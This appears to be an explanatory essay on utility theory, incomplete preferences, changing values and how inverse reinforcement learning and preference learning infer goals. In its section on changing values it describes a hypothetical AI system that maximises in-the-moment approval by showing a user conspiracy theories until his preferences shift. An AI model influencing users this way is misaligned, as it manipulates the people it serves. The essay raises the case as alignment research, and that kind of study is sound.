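John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would gain if each sometimes gave way. Suppose that without a contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. They sign a contract that sometimes cancels John's veto and sometimes David's, at random. If John's concession turns 10 percentage points of mushroom into anchovy, and David's turns 10 points of anchovy into pepperoni, they will get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 40%. Both are better off because the net effect is to replace 10 points of mushroom with pepperoni.

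A person torn between two values could make the same deal with herself, which would amount to adopting a more complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only when they fit a utility function.

Thornley replied that the veto causes the loss. Someone who follows his rule would already swap mushroom for anchovy if she could see that pepperoni was coming next, so the contract would gain her nothing. If she couldn't see it coming, she wouldn't know what she had missed and would have no reason to change her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their committee is inconsistent, because its members ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. They suggest that a designer or evolution might do the planning instead. That could explain why some machines or animals have complete preferences, but it doesn't show what a person would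 conclude by reflecting.

Wentworth answered that someone can plan ahead and still not know which offers she will get. Thornley replied that she can then treat her choice as a gamble. Suppose that taking the clarinet job gives the woman an even chance of moving to law at $85,000 later. On her two utility functions from the previous section, this gamble averages 17.5 and 16.25, while law at $80,000 scores 19 and 14. The law job scores higher than the gamble on the first function and lower on the second, so she may keep the law job.

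This is harder to accept than his first answer, because the gamble can't give her anything she likes less than her current job and might give her something she likes more. But the outcomes she likes no less include the clarinet, which is worse than the law job on one of her two functions, so she would be giving something up.

Philosophers are still working out what rationality requires of people with gaps in their preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that orthodox theory offers them no guidance, and argue for extending it to cover them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a person must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. On this principle, the woman must take Hare's coin toss with the $5,000 bonus.

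Wentworth also objected to Petersen that anyone who follows such a rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if her preferences were complete. Petersen compared her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Given the same choice tomorrow, it might go to the water.

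If unexpected options keep turning up, the options she has already refused can restrict what she may pick later, but Petersen proved that this restriction has a limit. Suppose she can rank law jobs against each other and music jobs against each other, but never a law job against a music job. However many offers she receives, the rule still lets her choose either the best law job or the best music job.

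### Four offers in a row

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for gaps, which forces a loss on anyone who doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's. Suppose the woman has law at $85,000 and knows that she will get four offers in this order:

1. law at $84,000
2. law at $80,000
3. the clarinet at $40,000
4. the clarinet at $39,000

The sequence ends when she accepts an offer. If she refuses all four, she keeps the law job at $85,000. She can't rank any of these law jobs against either clarinet job.

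She again works backwards. At the fourth offer she might choose either way. Refusing the third risks leaving her with the clarinet at $39,000 instead of $40,000, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the clarinet at $40,000. So she would accept the third, which makes the second offer a choice between law at $80,000 and the clarinet at $40,000. She might choose either. Refusing the first risks leaving her with law at $80,000 instead of $84,000, and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at $84,000. So she accepts $84,000, although she could have kept $85,000 by refusing every offer.

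Thornley's rule blocks this reasoning at the fourth offer. Once she has turned down the clarinet at $40,000, she won't take it at $39,000, so refusing the third offer is safe. Gustafsson concedes that his argument fails if rational people must stick to their plans unless they prefer to abandon them, but he denies that they must. The clarinet at $40,000 is gone by the fourth offer, and he thinks unavailable options should not affect what it is rational to choose.

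That principle is attractive when it stops people from spending more on a failing project because of what they have already spent. It is less attractive here, because her past refusal only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and remembering it saves her $1,000. Even if she isn't rationally required to follow the rule, she is rationally allowed to, and she loses nothing if she does. The pump therefore shows only that a person with gaps in her preferences needs a good memory or a consistent policy, not that she needs a complete ranking.

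This result matters because Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Continuity and the version of Independence that expected utility theory needs all assume Completeness. His arguments against cycles of strict preference and against the Allais choices do not assume it.

### Caring about the worst case

Lara Buchak holds that the Allais choices can be perfectly rational. In expected utility theory, the odds alone determine how much each prize counts. Buchak's risk-weighted theory also includes the person's attitude to risk, represented by a function r that turns probabilities into weights. A gamble's value starts with the utility of its worst prize. Each step up to a better prize adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least that better prize. If r(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², chances short of certainty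 count for less, and the person is cautious.

Suppose she has this cautious attitude, and her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The four Allais options come out as follows:

- A, a sure $1 million: 1
- B, a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C, an 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D, a 10% chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

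She prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. These preferences violate Independence, so although she has a utility function over sums of money, there is no utility function whose *expected value* she maximises. This matters to anyone trying to measure her utilities with lotteries. The traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff put Bangkok at 3/4 on her scale. If the traveller's r(*p*) is *p*², the same indifference puts it at 9/16.

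The main objection to the theory is that such a person can follow her preferences into a sure loss. In Gustafsson's money pump against the Allais choices, a coin toss will give her C on heads and B on tails. After the toss, she may pay $100 to swap C for D, or B for A, and she would pay in either case. Before the toss, the gamble without the swaps gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. With the swaps, her chances are the same, but every outcome is $100 worse. Foreseeing this, she would pay $50 in advance to cancel the swaps, although she could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing them.

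A defender of Buchak can reply that someone who makes the Allais choices should plan at the start to refuse both swaps and then stick to the plan. A person with gaps can do this without choosing against a preference. But when the coin lands tails, the person who makes the Allais choices has B, prefers A and has to turn it down. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference like this. Someone who judges whole plans rather than single choices will disagree, since the plan of refusing is better than the plan of paying however the coin lands. The pump makes the Allais choices look worse than gaps, but it doesn't prove that nobody could reasonably stand by them.

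### When people see the conflict

Savage himself made the usual Allais choices when he first saw the problem. After setting out the prizes ticket by ticket, he changed his mind and later wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." If most people reacted as he did, that would support the claim that reflection leads people to accept the axioms.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 by giving people Savage's argument for Independence and letting them choose again. The violations persisted. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 and got the same result.

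Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, including six axioms such as Transitivity and Independence. The researchers could then apply the selected rules on a participant's behalf. If she selected Transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, they could choose A over C for her. To check that participants weren't simply agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule requiring C over A in that case. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time.

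They then chose between lotteries designed to elicit violations. Those who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom and their choices, and could change their choices, give up the axiom, do some of both or leave both unchanged. In 47% of violations, they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. In just over a third, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it.

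These averages combine axioms that gave different results. Bayle and colleagues analysed the same data one axiom at a time and found that people revised their choices to fit Transitivity more often than to fit its reverse. The same was true of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a person who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. They found no reliable difference for Independence. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects.

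So the 2022 experiment does not really contradict the 1974 one, which was about Independence. People seem willing to correct some violations and not others. Bayle and colleagues suggest that conflicts with Independence are harder to recognise. If so, some people who stood by their choices may not have understood the problem. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of both kinds involve some "preaching", which may lead others to revise choices they were happy with. An hour in a laboratory also falls far short of ideal reflection.

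### One utility function, several or none

A person who reflected for long enough would probably remove the cycles from her preferences. People want their choices to be transitive and tend to correct violations when they see them. Cycles also cost a person money unless she is willing to act against her own preferences.

She might keep her Allais choices, and then no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function would represent her preferences. Insisting that anyone who keeps them hasn't reflected properly would make the reflection claim true by definition, rather than a prediction about what people would come to value.

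Her path is likely to matter most where her preferences have gaps. Thornley concedes that a person with a gap has no obvious reason to preserve it. If the woman came to prefer law to the clarinet, or the reverse, she would choose something she has nothing against now. She might spend a summer in a law office and settle on law, or spend it in an orchestra and settle on music. Either way, she could end up with a complete ranking without having made a mistake, and her present values would give her no grounds to object. Reflection would then lead to a utility function, but which one would depend on how she spent the summer.

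The arguments for completeness don't remove this dependence. Wentworth and Lorell's contract uses a random device to decide which veto to cancel, so even if everyone would end up with a utility function, their present values wouldn't determine which one they got. Gustafsson's four offers give her a reason to rank law against the clarinet, but no reason to rank either one higher.

Making choices consistent doesn't remove arbitrary influences on them either. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people's prices were orderly but depended on an arbitrary starting number. Someone who corrected only the inconsistencies in her prices would still be influenced by that number. To remove that influence, she would have to discover it and then find another way to decide what a keyboard is worth to her.

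Some conclusions would be the same whichever path she took. Even after a summer in the orchestra, she would still prefer law at $85,000 to law at $80,000. But if different paths lead her to rank law and the clarinet differently, the preferences common to all the paths still leave the two unranked.

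## Are values something other than a ranking of options?

Suppose the woman comes back from her summer in the law office with a complete ranking of every job she could take, with no cycles. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that even this ranking would leave out her values, because people use their values to produce rankings. Someone who has only the ranking doesn't know how she would judge a job that isn't on the list, or whether she would stand by her judgement after learning something new.

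### Thick and thin concepts

Two dinner guests both rank fish above pork, one because he dislikes the taste of pork and the other because her religion forbids it. The host then brings out sweets made with pork gelatine, which don't taste of pork. The first guest will probably eat them and the second won't, but the host can't work this out from how they ranked the main courses.

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous describes her as facing danger or hardship and praises her for it. Honesty, beauty, humour and health are also thick, while "better" is thin because it evaluates without describing.

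A preference also leaves out the person's reasons, whether it is a tendency to choose an option, a liking for it or a judgement that it is better overall. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, distinguishes these three senses and concludes that a helper has to know a person's reasons to predict her preferences in new situations in a way she would endorse.

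*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a change in American property law. Landowners used to have control of the space above their land to an indefinite height, so once there were aeroplanes, they could have sued every airline that flew over them. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. Someone who knew why people wanted to control the air above their houses could have foreseen that most of them would accept the change, but a list of their preferences from before the aeroplane would not have been enough to predict this.

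### From reasons to a preference

Many psychologists hold that people construct their preferences when a choice comes up instead of retrieving them from memory. If so, how someone asks a question can affect the answer, as it did with the safe bet and the long shot. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence for this theory, including experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the two rates conveyed the same information.

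Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the construction of a preference into three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. They mention the choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedoms. To see how the stages work, suppose that a mother faces this choice and scores her options out of ten:

| Option | Political freedom | Material security |
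|---|---|---|
| Stay without work | 9 | 2 |
| Stay with a part-time job | 9 | 4 |
| Emigrate | 2 | 8 |

**Evaluate.** She starts with the options and what she knows about them, and applies each of her values separately. This gives a score or a ranking for each value, as in the columns of the table. Applying a value takes more than reading off a feature such as height or price. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, she has to work out what somebody is trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it.

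To **commensurate** is to combine the scores into an overall ranking, sometimes with reasons attached. She prefers staying with a job to staying without one, because it is more secure and just as free. If she has no view about how much freedom she would give up for security, she has a preferential gap, which differs from indifference, between emigrating and either way of staying. (*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) likewise distinguishes conflict between values from indifference.) Now suppose her daughter falls ill, and paying for the medicine requires a security score of at least 5. If she treats 5 as a minimum, emigrating moves to the top of her ranking because she combines the scores differently, even though her scores for the two countries haven't changed.

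**Deciding** turns the overall ranking, with any gaps, into an action or a plan. She applies for a visa if her daughter is ill. If her daughter is well, she can rule out staying without work, but her ranking doesn't settle whether to take the part-time job or emigrate.

People can make mistakes at any stage. She might overestimate wages abroad when she evaluates, forget about the medicine when she commensurates, or miss the visa deadline after deciding to go. People also skip stages. A commuter who takes the same train every morning no longer weighs speed against comfort, though she could still cite both to defend the habit.

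Utility theory can do part of this by weighting the scores and adding them up, as the would-be lawyer's functions did with income and satisfaction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single function always gives a complete ranking and that it contains no reasons for the weights. A set of utility functions can leave some options unranked, but it still contains no reasons for the weights.

The three-stage model is so far a loose proposal. Because it replaces one function with three unspecified procedures, it can fit any behaviour, just as the 1-and-0 function could. It can rule out behaviour only once someone specifies the procedures, for example by stating what a person must consider to count as judging political freedom.

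### What a thicker record would contain

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems with what people value, together with the companies, markets and governments that use those systems. They think information about values gets lost on the way up. A user wants meaningful connection, her social media platform counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. To prevent this, they propose "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people care about. Such a record would include several things that a utility function omits:

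- Why she holds her preferences. She may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because she wants to be there for her children.
- How her values depend on one another. Integrity, for example, takes both honesty and courage.
- What her actions mean socially. An audience claps to show appreciation, and a person can join in without enjoying the clapping or expecting a reward.
- Which of her wants are values. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or may be giving in to pressure from others.
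- Which changes in her values she would endorse, and which came from manipulation or drift.

Utility theory handles the first of these better than Edelman and colleagues suggest. If being there for her children has high utility and health has none in itself, her beliefs about how illness would affect her family can explain why she looks after herself. But this works only when one value is a means to another. Courage is part of integrity, not a means to it, and a utility function can assign high utility to having both without recording how they are related.

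The distinction between values and other wants is more important. Sotala describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to those choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

Economists and philosophers have tried to "launder" preferences, replacing a person's actual ones with those she would have if she were well informed and free of bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must still decide what counts as well informed or biased, and that the theory of preference provides no way to do so. They are right, but a thick model has the same difficulty, because somebody must decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues accept this, and want to restrict the form a value can take, as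 grammar restricts the form of a sentence, while leaving it to people which values to hold.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) introduced a working example, the moral graph. In interviews, a language model asked people what they would pay attention to when answering hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some who first favoured a reply based on the Bible said, on reflection, that they would look for ways the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. Each value went on a card, and participants judged whether one card was wiser than another in a given situation. These judgements form the links of the graph. The graph therefore also contains rankings, but of ways of judging options instead of the options themselves.

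In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence that the cards describe what they cared about before the interview. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a person wanted from what the system suggested. An interview by a language model carries the same risk. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

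### Values that change

Utility functions and value cards both describe a person at one time. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people's values change with age, circumstances and their own choices. Teenagers care more than adults about novelty and their friends' approval, and older people increasingly prefer emotionally meaningful relationships. After a difficult choice, people often like the option they chose more than they did before and the one they rejected less, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand.

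Some of these changes are easy to represent. A woman who wants soup when she is hungry but not when she is full can have one fixed utility function if the description of each outcome includes her hunger. A change is harder to represent when she and her later self disagree about the same outcome.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He currently never wants to see them, even if he comes to believe them. If he did believe them, he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing them. Showing them to him once scores −100 by his current preferences and +100 by the preferences he would have afterward.

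If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures are worth

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The same three exposures are worth −300 by his present preferences. A system that adds up the score he gives each exposure at the time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead, and he will be satisfied with the result afterwards.

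Following a person's present preferences doesn't always protect him either. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that keeps following his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the preferences the person could come to have. They compared eight rules for such situations, including rules that follow the person's initial preferences, final preferences, or the preferences the person would have developed without the AI system. Each rule either rewards the system for influence the person may not want or makes it too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule allows only policies that all the person's possible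 selves would find at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

They add that the same numbers can also fit a case in which the influence seems welcome. If a reluctant child were given piano lessons, rather than shown conspiracy theories, and would grow to love them, many parents would side with the child's later self. So the right answer depends on something that isn't in the numbers.

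Thick models are supposed to distinguish improvements in a person's values from other changes. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. A grown pianist might well say that she now hears things in music that she used to miss. But Bob, who has come to believe conspiracy theories, would also say that he now sees what he used to miss. To tell the two cases apart, a helper needs to know whether the theories are true and how Bob came to believe them, as well as what he values.

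### Does anybody have a utility function?

Charlie Steiner, who works on how machines could learn human values, went further in 2022. He argued that people are collections of atoms, which don't have built-in utility functions. Observers attribute preferences to people, including themselves, because doing so is a convenient way to model them. Observers can model a person in several ways, so they can also attribute preferences to her in several ways, none of which yields the one correct utility function. In his view, a machine meant to help people should learn something more like a process they can trust.

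One reader replied that physicists can derive how an electron moves by finding the path that minimises or maximises a quantity called the action, so a person's utility function might exist in the physics of her body. Steiner answered that this doesn't make the function unique. We also don't want a machine to conclude that what people really want is to follow the laws of physics.

Steiner's argument is missing a step, because an abstraction can be convenient for observers and still have a correct value. A chair's centre of mass is an abstraction, but everyone who calculates it properly gets the same answer. Steiner has to show that equally good models of a person imply different preferences. The earlier evidence supports this for some preferences, such as the exact price of a keyboard or the choice between law and the clarinet, but much less for her preference for a higher salary in the same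 job.

The best defence of the opposite view starts from the claim that any agent with coherent preferences has a utility function. Imagine a machine that is perfectly aligned with a woman, and let its utility function count as hers. The commenter who put forward this defence on Steiner's post went on to reject it, for two reasons:

- The machine can judge well only where it has good stand-ins for what matters to her, and some possible situations will always be too complicated or too strange for that. At most it has a utility function over the situations it can judge.
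- Her preferences depend on her surroundings as well as on what is in her head. The machine has to keep adjusting as her surroundings change, so it can't settle on a final function without knowing her future.

The argument about strange situations shows only that the machine could not calculate the function, which might still exist. The argument about her surroundings is stronger. A defender could answer it by making the surroundings an input to the function, but then the function must compare outcomes that would leave her with different preferences, as in Bob's case. The defence is also circular as a way of finding out what she wants, because people would already need to know what she wants to recognise the machine as aligned with her.

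### What a summary can and can't do

Many defenders of utility functions can accept nearly all of this psychology. They can say that theories of reasons and construction explain where preferences come from, while a utility function, as Hausman insists, only summarises those preferences.

This reply works for a person whose verdicts are settled. If outcomes include whether a guest has kept his religion's rules, the two dinner guests have different utility functions, and the difference shows when the host offers the sweets. The mother's decision fits too, because staying with a sick daughter and no medicine is a different outcome from staying with a healthy daughter. If she still can't rank some options, a set of utility functions can represent those gaps. Even Carroll and colleagues accept that a function over whole histories can represent any overall verdict about what a machine should do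 for someone whose preferences change.

Utility functions also have a practical defence. Estimated utilities may be more precise than one person's guess about what is good for another, and a cautious helper can allow a margin of error for whatever the estimates leave out. For somebody choosing a train ticket, a function of price and journey time is probably enough.

The reply fails when the person has not yet reached a verdict. Before the first flight, a complete utility function for a landowner would have needed a number for an aeroplane crossing his field at a thousand feet. He had never considered the question, and the function could only record an answer, so somebody would first have had to work one out from his reasons.

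A utility function also fails to represent someone's choices when they depend on how the question is worded. If a patient accepts a treatment after reading its survival rate but refuses it after reading its death rate, no function over medical results fits both answers. Adding the wording to the description of each outcome would make a function fit, but it would treat the wording as something the patient cares about, while most patients would call its effect on their choice a mistake.

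If the outcomes include Bob's state of mind, one utility function can cover both of his selves and represent that he likes conspiracy theories only when he believes them. But to decide whether to show him his first conspiracy theory, the system has to weigh his present horror against his later satisfaction. A function that does this weighing contains somebody's judgement about which self should count, and Bob's two selves disagree about that too.

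## How do standard methods infer goals, and what do they take from utility theory?

Most methods for inferring goals do not address these disputes. They find a single reward function that explains what a person does and treat that function as her aims. The approach comes from economics, where the evidence was originally what people bought.

### From purchases to reward functions

When Samuelson proposed revealed preference in 1938, he hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). Economists could then state their assumptions as rules about purchases, without making claims about what goes on in people's heads. Later economists showed that these rules are equivalent to rules about preferences, and Afriat's theorem turned revealed preference into a way of measuring utility.

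Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends revealed preference from single choices, such as purchases, to sequences of actions whose benefits often come later. For example, a woman who climbs a steep hill on her way to work may dislike the climb but want to reach the park at the top. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose programmers, without IRL, would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

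Suppose that we know what a person does in every situation, or state, and number her actions so that the one she takes is always action 1. Ng and Russell proved that her behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities that action 1 leads from each state to each other state, Pₐ is the same table for action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state if she keeps taking action 1. So the condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to better states than action 1 does. In Oh's derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward of her current state cancels because she gets it whatever she does next.

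The woman on her way to work has one real choice. She can take the hill, which leads through the park to her office, or the street, which leads straight there. She takes the hill. If later rewards count in full, the condition becomes

R(hill) + R(park) ≥ R(street)

With R(street) = 0, she might dislike the hill (−1) and love the park (3), or mildly like both (1 each). All three rewards could also be 0, because 0 ≥ 0, and for the same reason a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any person and any behaviour. The zero function and the 1-and-0 function both fit everything she does, although the first implies that she wants nothing and the second that she wants exactly what she does.

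Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring, among the functions that fit, those that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and those with small rewards, which tends to leave most states at zero. These preferences help an algorithm settle on an answer, but they aren't evidence about the person. The problem remains in current work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) excludes the zero function by requiring non-negative rewards that add up to 1, but giving every state and action the same reward still fits.

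IRL takes the list R from utility theory. R gives each state one number, so the effort of the climb, the view and the chance of meeting a friend must all trade off against one another. When outcomes are uncertain, R cannot represent someone who gives one value strict priority, like the man who would not risk breaking a promise for money.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

If the woman takes the street even once, a strict preference for the hill no longer fits, and the method can only conclude that the two routes are equally good. Most later methods therefore use the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose the better option but not always. The probability of choosing option *a* is

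P(*a*) = exp(β × u(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × u(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the options *b*, and β is the rationality parameter. If there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and β is 1, the person chooses the better one with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%. Other values give:

| Utilities | β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 88% |
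| 2 and 0 | ½ | 73% |

At β = 0 she ignores the utilities, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option. The second and fourth rows predict the same choices because the formula contains only the product of β and the utility, so doubling every utility and halving β doesn't change the predictions. Adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change them either. When an action has later consequences, u(*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking it.

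*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that arrived at this formula separately. In economics, it comes from random utility models, where each option has some extra value that the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as a friend waiting on the street. The person always picks the best option overall. If the extra values follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices follow the formula. Some IRL researchers instead treat the variation in her choices as error. Others derive the formula by giving the person a reward for varying her actions.

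All three accounts predict the same 73% for a single choice. They differ in whether they attribute the other 27% to good reasons that nobody else can see, mistakes, or a taste for variety. A helper should leave her alone in the first and third cases and perhaps step in when she is making a mistake. But the helper can't determine which explanation is right just by counting her choices.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined a formula of this kind with prior knowledge to get a probability for each possible reward function. For example, a helper might at first think a man is equally likely to prefer tea to coffee by 1 or coffee to tea by 1, with β = 1. Each cup of tea he chooses multiplies the odds that he prefers tea by *e*, about 2.7, and each cup of coffee divides them by *e*. After three teas and one coffee, the odds are *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

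These methods can predict behaviour well. Rawat and Rust report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data held back from training. Researchers working with Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. For recommending routes on existing roads, it doesn't matter much why drivers like the routes they take.

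### Learning from ratings

Many people can recognise a good backflip but can't do one. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or game and say which was better. Developers of language models now do the same with pairs of replies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the probability that a rater prefers *x* to *y* as

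exp(β × G(*x*)) / (exp(β × G(*x*)) + exp(β × G(*y*)))

where G is the total reward of a clip or reply. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. If β is 1 and raters prefer one reply to another 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1. A 95% majority means a difference of about 2.9, and an even split means no difference. Developers usually train a second network to predict these rewards for new replies, and then train the language model to score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second network but, as Smart and colleagues note, still learns from sets of recorded preferences.

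Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than raters who don't. If a rater always picks the better clip, we learn only the order of the clips, as with Jill's list on lined paper. If raters make Boltzmann errors, we can also learn how much better one clip is from how often they err, because they make more errors when the clips are close in value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to get this kind of information. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann errors reveal these differences, but warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal them.

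Pooling raters also creates ambiguity, because a 73% majority might mean either that everyone slightly prefers the first reply or that 73 people in 100 strongly prefer it and 27 strongly prefer the other. In the second case, a difference of 1 doesn't match any rater's preference.

Forcing raters to pick one of the two also builds in Completeness. Suppose the would-be lawyer has to compare her three options in pairs. She picks at random between the clarinet and either law job, but picks the law job with the pay rise over the one without it 95% of the time. The random picks imply that all three jobs have the same reward, but the 95% implies that the rewards of the two law jobs differ by 2.9.

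No rewards fit both. If she rates each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards put the clarinet halfway between the two law jobs. They predict that she would choose law with the pay rise over the clarinet 66% of the time, although she has no preference between them. They also predict that she would choose law with the pay rise over the original law job only 79% of the time, which understates her one clear preference.

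### What stays hidden even if the model is right

Even if a person chose exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts and a helper could watch her forever, her choices would still leave much of her reward function undetermined.

One thing they leave open is its scale. In the table above, a woman who picks the better option 73% of the time may have a weak preference and choose carefully, or a strong preference and choose carelessly. This makes no difference to which option is best for her, but it matters to a helper who has to weigh her wishes against somebody else's. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by taking β as known. (The ambiguity gets much worse when the helper knows even less about how she turns her aims into choices.)

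Even with β fixed, many different reward functions predict the same choices. One way to construct them is reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Shaping gives the person a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back when she leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, the new reward for going from s to s′ by action *a* is

R′(s, *a*, s′) = R(s, *a*, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

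A bonus of 2 for the park is added on the hill, just before she enters the park, and subtracted in the park, just before she leaves. The reward on the hill rises from −1 to 1, and the reward in the park falls from 3 to 1. The route's total reward is 2 either way, so a woman who hates the hill and loves the park behaves exactly like one who mildly enjoys both.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out an even simpler function that always fits. Under the version of the model that economists use, the reward for an action can be the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. With β = 1 she takes the hill 88% of the time, so the reward for turning towards the hill is ln 0.88, about −0.13, and the reward for turning towards the street is ln 0.12, about −2.13. Everything after the turn has a reward of 0, so the difference between the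 routes is 2, as before. This function adapts the 1-and-0 function to a person who sometimes varies her route, and it implies that she cares which way she turns at her front door but not what she finds after that.

These reward functions all give the same difference between the two routes, so a helper who only compares routes on the existing map can use any of them. The choice matters when the map changes. Suppose the city closes the park and the hill path now leads to the street. The woman who hates the hill will stop climbing it, but a helper who has recorded a reward of 1 for the hill will keep sending her up it. Making the reward depend on where each step leads doesn't solve this, because nobody has seen her go from the hill to the street, so any reward for that step fits her observed behavior.

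Rawat and Rust describe an example of this kind of failure. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose learned reward depended on the original body, but it learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of shaping. The proof that this separation works assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state, but many human preferences are about the actions themselves.

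Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, a study of people who read novels in instalments set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, which seems reasonable. Rawat and Rust warn, however, that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". If a helper sets the park's reward to 0 for convenience, the hill's reward comes out as 2. The resulting function fits every walk the woman has taken but gives both places the wrong reward.

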